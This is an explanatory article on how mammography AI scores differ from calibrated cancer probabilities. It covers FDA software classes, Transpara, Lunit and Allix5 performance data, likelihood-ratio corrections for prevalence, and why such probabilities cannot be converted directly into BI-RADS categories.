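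A common limit has practical advantages that these models leave out. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between continuous evidence and a categorical decision. When everyone uses the same threshold, two patients with the same finding are more likely to get the same advice. Audits of category 3 also depend on a common limit, since their results would mean little if the limit had been 1% for some patients and 5% for others.

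Liability probably matters too. Flowers and colleagues describe the fear of missing a cancer as a powerful cause of excess biopsies, and suggest that agreed thresholds would support doctors who choose to wait. If a finding later proves to be cancer, a radiologist who waited at 1.5% can cite a published standard, while one who waited at 4% because the patient was 82 can cite only the reasoning in the report.

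Most of this conflict goes away if radiologists use the common 2% limit to assign the category but base the recommendation on the patient's circumstances, as BI-RADS has allowed since 2013. The doctor and patient can then decide to wait on a 4A finding. Biopsy should remain the default because the models are uncertain and the cancer rate in category 4A is often higher than it should be.

Even with this separation, an 82-year-old whose personal threshold is 4% cannot tell from category 4A whether her finding is above or below it, because the category covers risks from 2% to 10%. She could tell from a probability, which is a good reason to give doctors the number as well as the category. But the number would have to be accurate enough to distinguish a 3% risk from a 5% risk, and checking that would require the outcomes of several hundred findings rated at 3%.

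## What does a mammography AI score measure?

A patient who wants to know whether her risk of cancer is above or below 4% needs a probability, but many mammography AI systems return a score that only ranks images by suspicion. The score often runs from 1 to 100, and manufacturers describe it as a "likelihood" of cancer, so it is easy to mistake for a percentage.

### Three outputs that people call "risk"

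ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara and Lunit's INSIGHT MMG both return a suspicion score, which ranks images from least to most suspicious. The ranking can help a radiologist decide where to look most closely, but it does not show how many of the people with a given score have cancer.

A malignancy probability estimates the chance that a patient has cancer. The statistical model behind the 2012 decision analysis produced one for each patient. In *MammoSeek*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer model that also outputs a probability. Their experimental system includes a language model, but they considered such models poorly calibrated when asked for probabilities, so they used logistic regression, a formula that turns several measurements into one probability. They fitted it to 1,812 examinations with outcomes from pathology.

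Other software predicts future cancer. Allix5, which the US company Clairity markets as Clairity Breast, estimates the chance that a person will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years of a screening mammogram. The trade magazine ITN (2026) reported in February that a first clinical patient had received a score. FDA (2025) created a device class for this software and excluded detecting cancer, diagnosing it, and guiding how a radiologist reads the images from its intended use.

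A 4% probability would lead to different actions depending on what it refers to. If a mass has a 4% chance of being cancer now, doctors usually recommend a biopsy. If a person with a normal mammogram has a 4% chance of developing cancer within five years, there is nothing to biopsy, but a doctor might discuss extra screening or preventive medication.

### Detection, diagnosis and triage software

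US regulators classify radiology software by its task. The abbreviations in the table are common in product documents.

| Type of software | Task | What the radiologist receives |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Find areas that may be abnormal | Marks on the image |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Characterise a finding | Information about the finding, such as a score |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Find areas and characterise them | Marks with scores |
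| Triage (CADt) | Identify examinations to read sooner | A notification or a place in the queue |
| Future risk | Estimate the chance of later cancer | A probability or a risk category |

Transpara and Lunit INSIGHT MMG are detection and diagnosis software, while CogNet AI-MT+ is triage software. The FDA had cleared CogNet AI-MT+ by February 2026, according to *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026). Under the federal triage rule (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025), triage software does not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. A triage alert can therefore change when a radiologist reads a mammogram, but the radiologist still has to find the abnormality and decide what to do about it.

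Scores for detection and for diagnosis also need different tests. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt some of this software from review before sale. The agency explained that evaluating detection differs from evaluating a diagnostic score for a finding the user has defined. A radiologist who asks for a diagnostic score has already picked out something suspicious. Detection software searches the whole image, and most mammograms it searches contain no cancer.

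The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software. The FDA replied that at screening a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false positive without a biopsy. A clinic would have to compare scores with outcomes across many patients to notice that an update had made the scores too high.

### Transpara's two scales

Transpara scores each suspicious region and the examination as a whole. The 2022 FDA summary for version 1.7.2, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists region scores from 0 to 100 and examination scores from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint, Transpara's developer, set the examination scale so that about 10% of mammograms without cancer fell into each level.

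A score of 10 therefore means that the examination looked more suspicious than about 90% of cancer-free examinations, not that the chance of cancer is 100% or even 10%. In the earlier invented screening population of 10,000 people, 60 have cancer, and about 994 of the 9,940 without cancer would score 10. Even if all 60 people with cancer also scored 10, only 60 of the 1,054 people at that level (5.7%) would have cancer. For any level to reach 2%, it would need at least 21 of the 60 cancers, so at most two of the ten levels could reach it.

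According to the summary FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter, version 2.1.0 scores regions from 1 to 100 and again gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 or one of three labels: "low", "intermediate" or "elevated". ScreenPoint tested the software on 5,730 standard two-dimensional mammograms, 750 of them with cancer, and reported its sensitivity at three operating points. The table applies those results to the invented screening population.

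| Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Share of flagged with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive mode | 97.4% | 70% | 58 | 2,982 | 1.9% |
| Specific mode | 95.2% | 80% | 57 | 1,988 | 2.8% |
| "Elevated" | 80.8% | 97% | 48 | 298 | 14% |

A positive result from the same software could thus mean a chance of cancer of about 2%, 3% or 14%, depending on the operating point. These figures are probably too high for real screening. ScreenPoint's test images came from centres that did both screening and diagnostic work, and half the cancers were larger than about 16 mm. Cancers at routine screening may be smaller or fainter, in which case the software would miss more of them.

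The table also shows that a score can rank high even when the probability of cancer is low. If all three operating points apply to the same score, about 9 people with cancer and 1,690 without would pass the specific-mode cut-off but not reach "elevated", a cancer rate of 0.5%. Their scores would be higher than those of at least 80% of cancer-free examinations, yet their chance of cancer would be about average for people at screening, because most of the cancers are in the "elevated" group.

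According to Transpara's indications for use, patient care decisions should not be made "solely on the basis of analysis by Transpara". The general federal rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (2026), likewise leaves diagnostic and management decisions to the clinical user. These provisions make the radiologist responsible for the decision but don't help them judge how much weight to give a particular score.

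### Lunit's abnormality score

Lunit's system gives each suspicious area and each breast an "abnormality score" from 1 to 100. The breast score is the highest score of any area in either of the two views, according to a comparison table in Innolitics' copy of the 2021 FDA summary. In that comparison, Lunit had no score for the whole examination and Transpara had none for the breast, so a radiologist using both systems could see two numbers for the same patient that measured different things.

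Lunit tells users that its scale is not linear, so a score of 90 is not three times as suspicious as a score of 30. It also says that a high score does not mean a worse prognosis, because the software estimates whether a lesion is cancer, not how dangerous the cancer would be. A small, slow-growing cancer with a typical appearance can score higher than an aggressive one that is hard to see.

The FDA cleared an updated version, 1.1.10, in April 2026. In a test on 2,412 mammograms, it had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 81.5% at the default cut-off of 0.1, according to FDA (2026). That cut-off presumably corresponds to 10 on the 100-point scale, so the highest examination score in Transpara would only just count as positive in Lunit's system. At that sensitivity and specificity, about 49 people with cancer and 1,835 without would be above the cut-off in the invented screening population.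 Their average chance of cancer would be 2.6%, but someone who scored 11 would probably have a much lower chance, because the average includes people with scores in the 90s.

The update also changed what a positive result meant. The 2021 version had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 75.6%, which would put the average chance of cancer after a positive result at 2.1%, compared with 2.6% for the updated version. Part of the difference may come from a different cut-off, since the older summary does not state the one used. A clinic that knew from experience how often a positive result proved to be cancer would still need to check again after installing the update.

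### Ranking well and being calibrated

Most studies of mammography AI report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without. An AUC of 1 means every cancer scores higher than every cancer-free case, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives 1,000 people a 2% probability and 20 of them have cancer, it is calibrated for that group. A system can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Dividing all of a calibrated system's scores by ten wouldn't change their order, so the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be ten times too low. In the invented screening population, a program that gave everyone a probability of 0.6% would be calibrated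 on average but couldn't distinguish people with cancer from people without it.

The US rule for detection and diagnosis software requires accuracy measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but does not mention calibration. For software that predicts future cancer, the FDA requires developers to compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range of predictions.

For example, Clairity tested Allix5 on 77,511 examinations of 44,112 patients at five US sites, and Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces the results. The researchers divided the examinations into ten equal groups by predicted risk. They then estimated how many people in each group had a cancer diagnosis within five years, allowing for incomplete follow-up. They repeated the analysis without "current cancers", those diagnosed within 90 days of a positive screening result.

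| Group by predicted risk | Predicted, everyone | Observed, everyone | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| Seventh tenth | 2.91% | 3.20% | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| Ninth tenth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

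Allix5's predictions were close to the observed rates for the group as a whole, so doctors can read its number as an approximate percentage. Its AUC was only 0.70, compared with 0.96 for Transpara on two-dimensional mammograms, which means it ranks people less well. However, predicting a cancer that may not exist yet is much harder than detecting an existing one.

The highest tenth is an exception once current cancers are left out. Excluding them removed only 439 examinations, fewer than 1% of the total, but the average prediction in this group was then 8.65%, about 1.5 times the observed rate of 5.73%. This matters because doctors are supposed to look at the Allix5 result after the radiologist has read the mammogram. By then the radiologist will have recalled most people with a visible cancer, so the result will mainly affect the others.

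The FDA accepted this error because US guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention above a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3.0%. A person whose true risk is 6% is over both thresholds whether the software gives 6% or 9%. The agency required a caution on scores above 5% and noted that scores above 10% are especially likely to be too high. The FDA's reasoning holds when the decision depends only on whether risk is above 3%, but it is less convincing for a patient weighing the side effects of a preventive drug, who could well decide differently at 6% than at 9%.

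Good calibration overall can also hide errors in particular groups. Clairity tested whether the mismatch between predicted and observed risk was within limits fixed in advance. Among everyone screened, the software did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for Asian patients, people under 50, people aged 65 or over, or people with breast implants. When the analysis excluded current cancers, the software also did not demonstrate acceptable calibration for Black or Hispanic patients, or on the Lorad Selenia, one of the two mammography machines in the study. It met the limits on the other machine, the Selenia Dimensions.

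Some of these failures may only mean that there were too few cancers to tell. That is plausible for people with implants, whose group included 21 cancers, but less so for people under 50, who had more than 20,000 examinations. When current cancers were excluded, software exactly at the limit would show a smaller mismatch than the under-50 group's 96% of the time. One such result among 13 subgroups could still be chance, but a doctor should be cautious about reading a 45-year-old's score as a percentage.

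Small differences between images also affect the predicted risk. Clairity altered 102 examinations to imitate repeat visits with slightly different positioning and exposure. The median change in predicted risk was 0.2 percentage points, but the mean was 0.8, so some results changed much more. If someone's risk is near the 3.0% threshold, a second mammogram on the same day could move it across.

### Correcting for how common cancer is

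A probability that is right in one population will be wrong in another where cancer is more or less common. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of cancer in the population before anyone looks at the AI result, and the posterior odds are the odds among people with that result. The likelihood ratio is how often the result occurs in people with cancer divided by how often it occurs in people without cancer.

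The same AI score can correspond to different probabilities of cancer in different populations. Suppose a score corresponds to a 2% chance of cancer in a screening population where 0.5% of people have cancer. The prior odds are 1 to 199 and the posterior odds are 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio is 199/49, or about 4.06. If the image evidence has the same strength in a clinic where 5% of people have cancer, the prior odds there are 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4.06 gives posterior odds of about 0.214, or a probability of 17.6%. For a finding after work-up, 2% is the upper limit of BI-RADS category 3, and 17.6% is in category 4B.

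The correction explains why test-set results look so impressive. Transpara's "elevated" label has a likelihood ratio of about 27 (80.8% divided by 3%). In ScreenPoint's test set, where 13% of the two-dimensional mammograms had cancer, about 80% of the mammograms with that label would have cancer, compared with 14% in the invented screening population.

Developers can apply the same correction to a model built on data with an unusually large share of cancers. In the American test set for MammoSeek, 111 of 444 examinations (25%) had cancer. If a system's probabilities were calibrated to that set, an output of 50% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 3, which would give a 1.8% probability of cancer in a screening population with a 0.6% cancer rate. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC.

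The formula assumes that the image evidence is equally strong in both populations. This assumption fails in the most obvious use of the formula, adjusting a screening score for recalled patients, about 5% of whom had cancer in the earlier example. Radiologists recalled these patients because their images looked suspicious, so those without cancer are more likely to have high AI scores than cancer-free people in general. The likelihood ratio among recalled patients is therefore lower than 4.06, and the 18% estimate would be too high because it counts the same suspicious appearance twice. The formula works better when cancer is more common for a reason that the images do not show, such as an inherited mutation.

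### Why a cut-off may not work elsewhere

Many systems turn the score into a yes-or-no result at a fixed cut-off. Ding and colleagues tested how a cut-off chosen on one dataset performs on another. They used a public cancer classifier from New York University (NYU), chose the cut-off that gave 90% specificity on mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, and then applied it unchanged to VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset. They did the same with Mammo-CLIP, another image model.

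| Classifier | AUC, Emory | AUC, VinDr | Sensitivity and specificity, Emory | Sensitivity and specificity, VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU cancer classifier | 0.796 | 0.797 | 45% and 90% | 24% and 99% |
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.790 | 0.780 | 45% and 87% | 20% and 99% |

The NYU classifier ranked examinations equally well in both datasets, but its sensitivity fell by almost half. This can happen if the scores of all the new images are lower by a similar amount. The order, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but fewer images with or without cancer reach the cut-off. Ding and colleagues describe the image-model scores as shifted on the Vietnamese data. A logistic regression that combined only such scores also had low sensitivity (28% at 97% specificity) despite an AUC of 0.83.

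The shift also changed how strongly a positive result indicated cancer. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was 4.5 at Emory (45% divided by 10%) and roughly 24 on the Vietnamese data (24% divided by 1%). Someone who applied the Emory ratio to the Vietnamese data and adjusted only for how common cancer was would have seriously underestimated the chance that a positive result was correct.

Differences between the datasets may account for part of this. At Emory, a positive case was a cancer confirmed by pathology within a year. In VinDr-Mammo, it was a breast that radiologists had put in BI-RADS category 4 or 5, and many category 4 findings are benign. The test would count a low score for one of those benign findings as a miss, even though the score was right. The Emory set also had more difficult cases, since a quarter of its examinations had led to a biopsy with a benign result. The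 test is good evidence that a clinic should check a cut-off before using it, but weaker evidence of how many cancers the NYU classifier would miss in Vietnam.

Transpara's results also varied between test sets, even with pathology as the reference standard. ScreenPoint tested version 2.1.0 on two sets of digital breast tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) exams. At the "elevated" cut-off, specificity was 97% in both sets, but sensitivity was 78.4% in one and 67.1% in the other. The second set had only 172 cancers, but the confidence intervals do not overlap. When the software could compare the images with earlier ones, sensitivity in the second set rose to 74.9%. A patient's score may therefore depend on whether the clinic has her old mammograms.

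ScreenPoint found no differences between subgroups defined by ethnicity, age or breast density. This suggests there are no large differences, but smaller ones could have been missed because some groups were small. For example, with 37 cancers among Black patients, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

A clinic can correct a shifted cut-off fairly easily if the scores still rank examinations well. Almost everyone at screening is free of cancer, so the clinic can collect scores from its recent examinations and choose the cut-off that flags the top 10%. About 900 examinations are enough to set that share to within two percentage points, without any follow-up. Checking sensitivity takes far more work, because only people with cancer count towards it. An estimate within ten percentage points needs about 100 cancers, or some 16,000 screening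 examinations with a year of follow-up. The clinic would need enough cancers at every level of the scale to attach a reliable probability to each score.

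## Why can a probability not be converted directly into a BI-RADS category?

Suppose a clinic's software gives well-calibrated probabilities of cancer. BI-RADS attaches a percentage range to most categories, which suggests a simple conversion rule. A probability up to 2% would be category 3, above 2% to 10% would be 4A, above 10% to 50% 4B, above 50% to under 95% 4C, and 95% or higher category 5.

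Summaries written for programmers can encourage this reading. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on preparing mammography datasets for AI, describes categories 3, 4 and 5 mainly by their risk ranges. It also notes that screening results usually fall only in categories 0, 1 and 2, a restriction the risk ranges do not explain.

The rule fails on ordinary screening. In the invented population of 10,000, radiologists did not recall 9,000 people, and 10 of those had cancer. That rate of about 0.1% is above zero and below 2%, so under the rule all 9,000 would be in category 3 and would return in six months. Adding a lower limit could fix this, but the rule would still fail for patients who need something other than waiting.

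### Six patients at 1.5%

Six hypothetical patients each receive a probability of 1.5% from the software. The rule would put them all in category 3 and recommend another mammogram in six months, which is wrong for all six.

| What the radiologist has | Missing information | Next step | BI-RADS category for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram with a dense area visible on only one view | Whether it is a real finding or overlapping normal tissue | Extra views | 0 (more imaging) |
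| Screening mammogram with a dense area on both views; earlier mammograms are at another clinic | Whether the area is new | Obtain the earlier mammograms | 0 (earlier mammograms) |
| Group of calcifications on standard views | The shape of the specks | Magnified views | 0 (more imaging) |
| Oval mass with a sharp edge at screening | Whether it is a cyst or solid | Ultrasound | 0 (more imaging) |
| Normal mammogram of a patient with a lump | What the lump is | Ultrasound and clinical examination | 1 for the mammogram alone |
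| Mammogram during chemotherapy for a proven cancer that no longer shows | The biopsy result, which the software did not have | Continue to definitive treatment | 6 |

The dense area seen on one view may not be a separate structure. A teaching-case article in Applied Radiology cites Sickles's finding that more than 80% of such areas are overlapping normal tissue. If an extra view confirms this, the patient can return to routine screening. Areas that prove real have outcomes similar to those of other findings for which radiologists recall patients, so they need a proper work-up now.

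A focal asymmetry is a dense area that appears on both views but lacks the outline of a mass. If earlier mammograms show that it has been there for years, it is probably normal tissue. If it is new or has grown, Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *BI-RADS 3*, advise biopsy, because more than 12% of such asymmetries found at screening are cancer. BI-RADS v2025 no longer has a separate term for new or growing asymmetries, but Minichetti and colleagues stress that they are as important as before.

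The 1.5% could be an average of these two situations. If one asymmetry in ten is new and has a 12% risk, and the other nine are old and have a risk of about 0.3%, the average is roughly 1.5%. Once the earlier mammograms arrived, each patient's risk would be either 12% or about 0.3%. Most would need no follow-up and the rest would need a biopsy, so a six-month wait would not be appropriate for any of them.

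Standard views may be too coarse to show the shapes of individual calcifications. Magnified views might show only round ones, which can be category 3, or amorphous ones, which need a biopsy. In one case in Applied Radiology, a 60-year-old woman had a group containing both kinds. The radiologist chose category 3, although the most worrying shape in a group should determine the category. Six months later the calcifications had not changed, but they were classified as 4A on another reading, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ.

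Ultrasound might show that the oval mass is a simple cyst, which needs no follow-up, or an irregular solid mass, which needs a biopsy. Lee and colleagues use the cyst as an example of why radiologists should not assign category 3 at screening. The patient would come back for repeat imaging of a cyst that ultrasound could have identified immediately.

For the patient with a lump, the low probability may accurately summarize the mammogram and still be a poor guide to her care. AAFP's *Guide to Mammography Reports*, written for family doctors, explains that a patient with a lump and a negative mammogram is usually referred to a surgeon next. Applied Radiology describes a 39-year-old woman whose lump did not show on the mammogram. Ultrasound showed a 7 mm mass without a smooth outline, but the radiologist still chose category 3. At six months the mass measured 2 cm and the cancer had spread to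 a lymph node in her armpit.

Information from outside the breast image can also change the category. The ACR assigns category 4 to enlarged lymph nodes in one armpit with nothing suspicious in the breast, because they may come from a hidden cancer. If the patient has an infected cat scratch on that arm, the nodes are category 2. Software that receives only the mammogram cannot distinguish these patients.

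The rule fails most clearly for proven cancers. Drug treatment before surgery sometimes shrinks a tumour until it disappears from the images, and software that looks for tumours could then reasonably return a low probability. Minichetti and colleagues explain that the patient still stays in category 6. Category 6 can also cover findings that would score high. In breast MRI, BI-RADS v2025 lets radiologists include a suspicious spot within 2 cm of the known cancer if it adds no more than 2 cm to the total extent and would not change treatment (ACR).

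### Good probabilities, poor categories

One experiment suggests that AI models can be better at estimating the chance of cancer than at choosing a BI-RADS category. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) gave mammograms of 179 women to four general-purpose AI models that accept images: ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1 Pro, Sonnet-4.6 and Muse Spark. They also gave the models a summary of the BI-RADS rules and asked for a category, a biopsy decision and a probability of cancer from 0 to 100. Three radiologists made the same assessments. The table gives the results on standard mammograms with the lesion outlined for the models but not for the radiologists.

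| Task | AI models | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Category from 1 to 5 (accuracy) | 31–45% | 57–67% |
| Biopsy or no biopsy (accuracy) | 61–75% | 85–90% |
| Ranking cancers above benign findings by probability (AUC) | 0.76–0.87 | 0.81–0.88 |

The two best models ranked cancers about as well as the radiologists did, but every model was clearly worse at deciding who needed a biopsy. The outlines improved probability estimates for three of the four models but did not significantly improve any model's biopsy decisions.

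Part of the gap arises because Abbasian Ardakani and colleagues judged probabilities against pathology or long-term follow-up, but judged categories and biopsy decisions against the opinion of two breast radiologists. A model that advised against biopsy of a benign finding would be marked wrong if the radiologists had put it in category 4. A biopsy decision also depends on the choice of cut-off, which does not affect the AUC. The experiment shows that a good AUC is not evidence of good category assignment, though it does not prove that the models would have harmed patients.

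### When is category 3 valid?

Besides a risk of 2% or less, category 3 requires a completed diagnostic work-up and a type of finding that doctors can safely watch. Applied Radiology warns against using the category as a "safety net" when the radiologist cannot decide whether to dismiss or biopsy a finding.

Three mammographic findings qualify, each under certain conditions. A mass must be solid, round or oval, circumscribed and free of calcifications, and Lee and colleagues add that no visible part of its margin may look suspicious. Calcifications must form a single group of round specks, confirmed on magnified views. A focal asymmetry must have no calcifications or distortion of the surrounding tissue. All three normally qualify only on a first mammogram or when no earlier images are available, because a finding that looks the same but is new or growing needs a biopsy.

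Radiologists have some discretion beyond this list. For instance, they may use category 3 for calcifications that look like early scarring after an injury, or when a switch from two-dimensional to three-dimensional mammography makes it hard to tell whether a finding has changed. Michaels (2016) supports follow-up of some changing findings, since many benign findings change. Michaels lists several common mistakes, including an incomplete work-up, the wrong descriptors and too much trust in a normal ultrasound scan.

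These conditions limit category 3 to findings similar to those in the follow-up studies. Waiting also serves as a test, which works if a cancer would visibly change within a few months and still be treatable. A low probability of cancer does not show that it would.

Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible mass, is an example. Radiologists may follow it only if it matches the scar of an earlier operation. Applied Radiology describes a 45-year-old woman whose distortion was assigned category 3 even though she had no history of breast surgery. It looked the same six months later, but the second radiologist correctly recommended surgery, since a stable distortion can be cancer. In this patient it was benign. The calcifications in the 60-year-old woman were also unchanged after six months, and they were cancer.

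In another of the journal's cases, a radiologist used category 3 as a substitute for a test the patient could not get. The patient, a 66-year-old woman, had a dense area on one view of her first mammogram, and ultrasound found nothing. The radiologist chose category 0 and recommended MRI, then changed the category to 3 when her insurer refused to pay. Six months later she had a 3 cm invasive cancer. The insurer's refusal did not make the finding less suspicious, so it should not have changed the category. Choosing follow-up may still have been defensible, since it was an acceptable option for such a finding, along with biopsy or surgical removal.

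The journal chose these cases for teaching, so they do not show how often misuse of category 3 delays a diagnosis. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study that is a better guide to ordinary practice, in which 1.86% of category 3 findings after a recall from screening proved to be cancer within two years. That rate is already close to the 2% limit, and adding findings that do not meet the category's conditions could easily push it over.

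Missed visits are another reason not to use category 3 at screening, because a patient who did not return would have had no work-up. In a study that Lee and colleagues cite, 83.3% of patients attended the first six-month visit but only 53.9% attended at 24 months.

### One finding or the whole patient?

Even after a complete work-up, a probability may refer to one finding, one breast or the whole examination. Suppose a patient has two findings, each with an independent 2% chance of being cancer. The chance that both are benign is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the chance that at least one is cancer is 3.96%.

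If the software reported this as a probability for the examination, the conversion rule would produce a 4A and a biopsy recommendation. But neither finding exceeds the 2% limit, and each biopsy samples only one finding, so it would have a 2% chance of finding cancer regardless of the patient's other findings. Under the threshold formula, 2% is the break-even point for a biopsy.

An examination probability of about 4% could come from one finding at 4% or from four findings at 1% each. Doctors would usually advise biopsy for the single finding at 4% but for none of the four at 1%. The doctor needs to know each finding's probability to tell these patients apart.

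The patient's chance of cancer also depends on whether the findings are independent. If the two findings were so alike that either both were cancer or both were benign, that chance would still be 2%. Findings in the same patient often resemble each other. On ultrasound, Lee and colleagues advise judging several masses separately and taking the category from the most suspicious one. When several similar masses appear in both breasts, they may all be benign (category 2). ACR likewise treats multiple, mostly smooth-edged masses in both breasts as a benign pattern. A program that assumed independence would wrongly give ten such masses at 0.5% each an examination probability of 4.9%, although having so many similar masses is a reason to worry less.

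A probability for the whole examination is suitable for deciding whether to recall a patient, because the radiologist can look at everything at the recall visit, but not for deciding whether to biopsy a particular mass.

### The opposite error: from a category to a probability

Some AI systems predict the BI-RADS category instead of the probability of cancer, and report whichever category is most likely. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show that the patient's risk may lie outside the range for that category, although a doctor might assume it lies inside.

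A model estimates which category a reference radiologist would assign after a complete work-up. For one patient it gives a 70% probability to category 3 and 30% to category 4A. Among findings that the radiologist really would put in these categories, the cancer rates are 1% and 6%. The patient's risk is the average of the cancer rates, weighted by the probability of each category:

R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

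Here R is the patient's risk of cancer, each q is the model's probability for a category, and each r is the cancer rate in that category. In this example, R = 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%. Of 1,000 patients with the same output, about 700 would be in category 3, about 7 of them with cancer, and about 300 would be in category 4A, about 18 of them with cancer.

The most likely category for this finding is "probably benign" (category 3), but its cancer risk is above the 2% limit for that category. This is possible because the limit applies to findings that are in category 3, and this one has only a 70% chance of being in it. With these cancer rates, category 3 is the most likely label whenever its probability is above 50%, but the risk does not fall to 2% until that probability reaches 80%. A system that reported only the label would give the same output whether the probability of category 3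 was 51% or 99%.

A patient's cancer risk can be much higher than the cancer rate of the most likely category if the remaining probability is on a high-risk category. Humpherys and Jones compare two outputs that both assign a 70% probability to a category with a 1% cancer rate. If the other 30% goes to a category with a 2% rate, the patient's risk is 1.3%. If it goes to one with a 90% rate, the risk is 27.7%.

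Their formula depends on two assumptions:

- The model's probabilities for the categories are correct for this patient.
- Once the category is known, nothing else in the patient's information changes the risk of cancer.

The second assumption is doubtful for borderline findings. If a model rated a finding as probably category 3 but the radiologist chose 4A, the finding is likely to be a mild example of 4A, with a risk below the average of 6%. Similarly, a category 3 finding that looked somewhat like 4A may have a risk above 1%. If the two rates for such findings were 3.5% and 1.2%, the patient's risk would be 1.9%, and the apparent conflict with the 2% limit would disappear. Humpherys and Jones recognise that the margin is narrow, and calculate that if each cancer rate could be wrong by half a percentage point, the true risk could be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.0%.

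The first assumption can fail when a clinic sees a different mix of patients. Suppose the ratio of category 3 to category 4A findings was 90 to 10 where the developers built the model but is 60 to 40 at the clinic. The correction works the same way as the one for cancer prevalence. The model's odds of category 3 are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing by the old odds of 9 and multiplying by the new odds of 1.5 gives odds of 0.39, or a 28% probability of category 3 and 72% of 4A. The patient's risk becomes 0.28 × 1% + 0.72 × 6%, or 4.6%. The most likely category also changes from 3 to 4A, although the images are identical. This calculation assumes that findings within each category look the same at both sites and have the same cancer rates.

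A result of 2.5% from the formula does not by itself justify relabeling the case as 4A. Humpherys and Jones warn that BI-RADS is "not a numerical bin into which an arbitrary risk estimate can be inserted". Category 4A records that a radiologist found something suspicious on the images. In the example, the risk is 2.5% only because nobody yet knows what the reference radiologist would conclude. Once that radiologist has read the 1,000 examinations, 700 patients have a 1% risk, 300 have a 6% risk, and none has a 2.5% risk. The 2.5% estimate is a good reason to read the images carefully, and the category should come from that reading.

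### Are categories only a crude substitute for probabilities?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, seems to make categories unnecessary. A doctor who knows the probability of cancer and the consequences of each action can calculate the best action. Replacing the probability with a category can only lose information, as it did for the 82-year-old who could not tell from category 4A whether her risk was above 4%.

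Decision models of biopsy and follow-up, such as the one in *Optimal policies for reducing unnecessary follow up mammography*, work on this principle and need no final BI-RADS category. A defender of this approach could argue that the six patients at 1.5% only show what happens when software lacks information, and that both its probability and the recommended action would change if it received the old mammograms, the ultrasound images and the pathology report.

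This is largely correct, but somebody has to decide whether to obtain that information, and the 1.5% alone is not enough to decide. The value of further imaging depends on what it might show and whether the result would change what the doctor does. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have a mass with a 1.5% risk of cancer on the mammogram, so 15 of them have cancer. Follow-up is better than biopsy at 1.5%, so without more imaging they would all wait six months. Suppose ultrasound would divide them as follows.

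| Ultrasound result | Patients | With cancer | Risk | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cyst | 700 | 0 | 0% | Routine screening |
| Solid, oval, smooth outline | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | Six-month follow-up |
| Solid, irregular | 50 | 13 | 26% | Biopsy |

The scan leads to 50 biopsies, 13 for cancer and 37 for benign masses. At a 2% threshold, the benefit of biopsying one cancer now equals the harm of 49 benign biopsies. If the harm of one benign biopsy is the unit, the net benefit is 13 × 49 − 37 = 600, or 0.6 per patient scanned. Ultrasound uses no radiation or needle, so a scan surely does much less harm than that. It also spares 700 people the follow-up visits.

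A patient whose mass still has a 1.5% risk after a good ultrasound scan would gain almost nothing from repeating the scan, and six-month follow-up is the best choice. She has the same probability of cancer as the 1,000 patients had before their scans, and the consequences of biopsy are the same, but the best next step is different.

Decision theory can handle this if the analysis includes further imaging as an action. Pauker and Kassirer's method already had testing as an option, but the breast models often leave it out. The 2012 model by Burnside and colleagues excludes ultrasound and MRI. Its data came from both screening and diagnostic examinations, and it treats a 12% risk the same after either. A radiologist who saw a partly hidden mass at screening would usually recall the patient for a work-up before recommending a biopsy.

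There is some evidence that better imaging resolves many findings that would otherwise lead to follow-up. Lee and colleagues cite a study of three-dimensional mammography in which the share of diagnostic mammograms in category 3 fell from 33.3% to 16.4% over three years, while the share in categories 4 and 5 did not change. Radiologists could see that many focal asymmetries were normal tissue, and told those patients so instead of asking them to come back. Other changes in practice may also have contributed to the fall.

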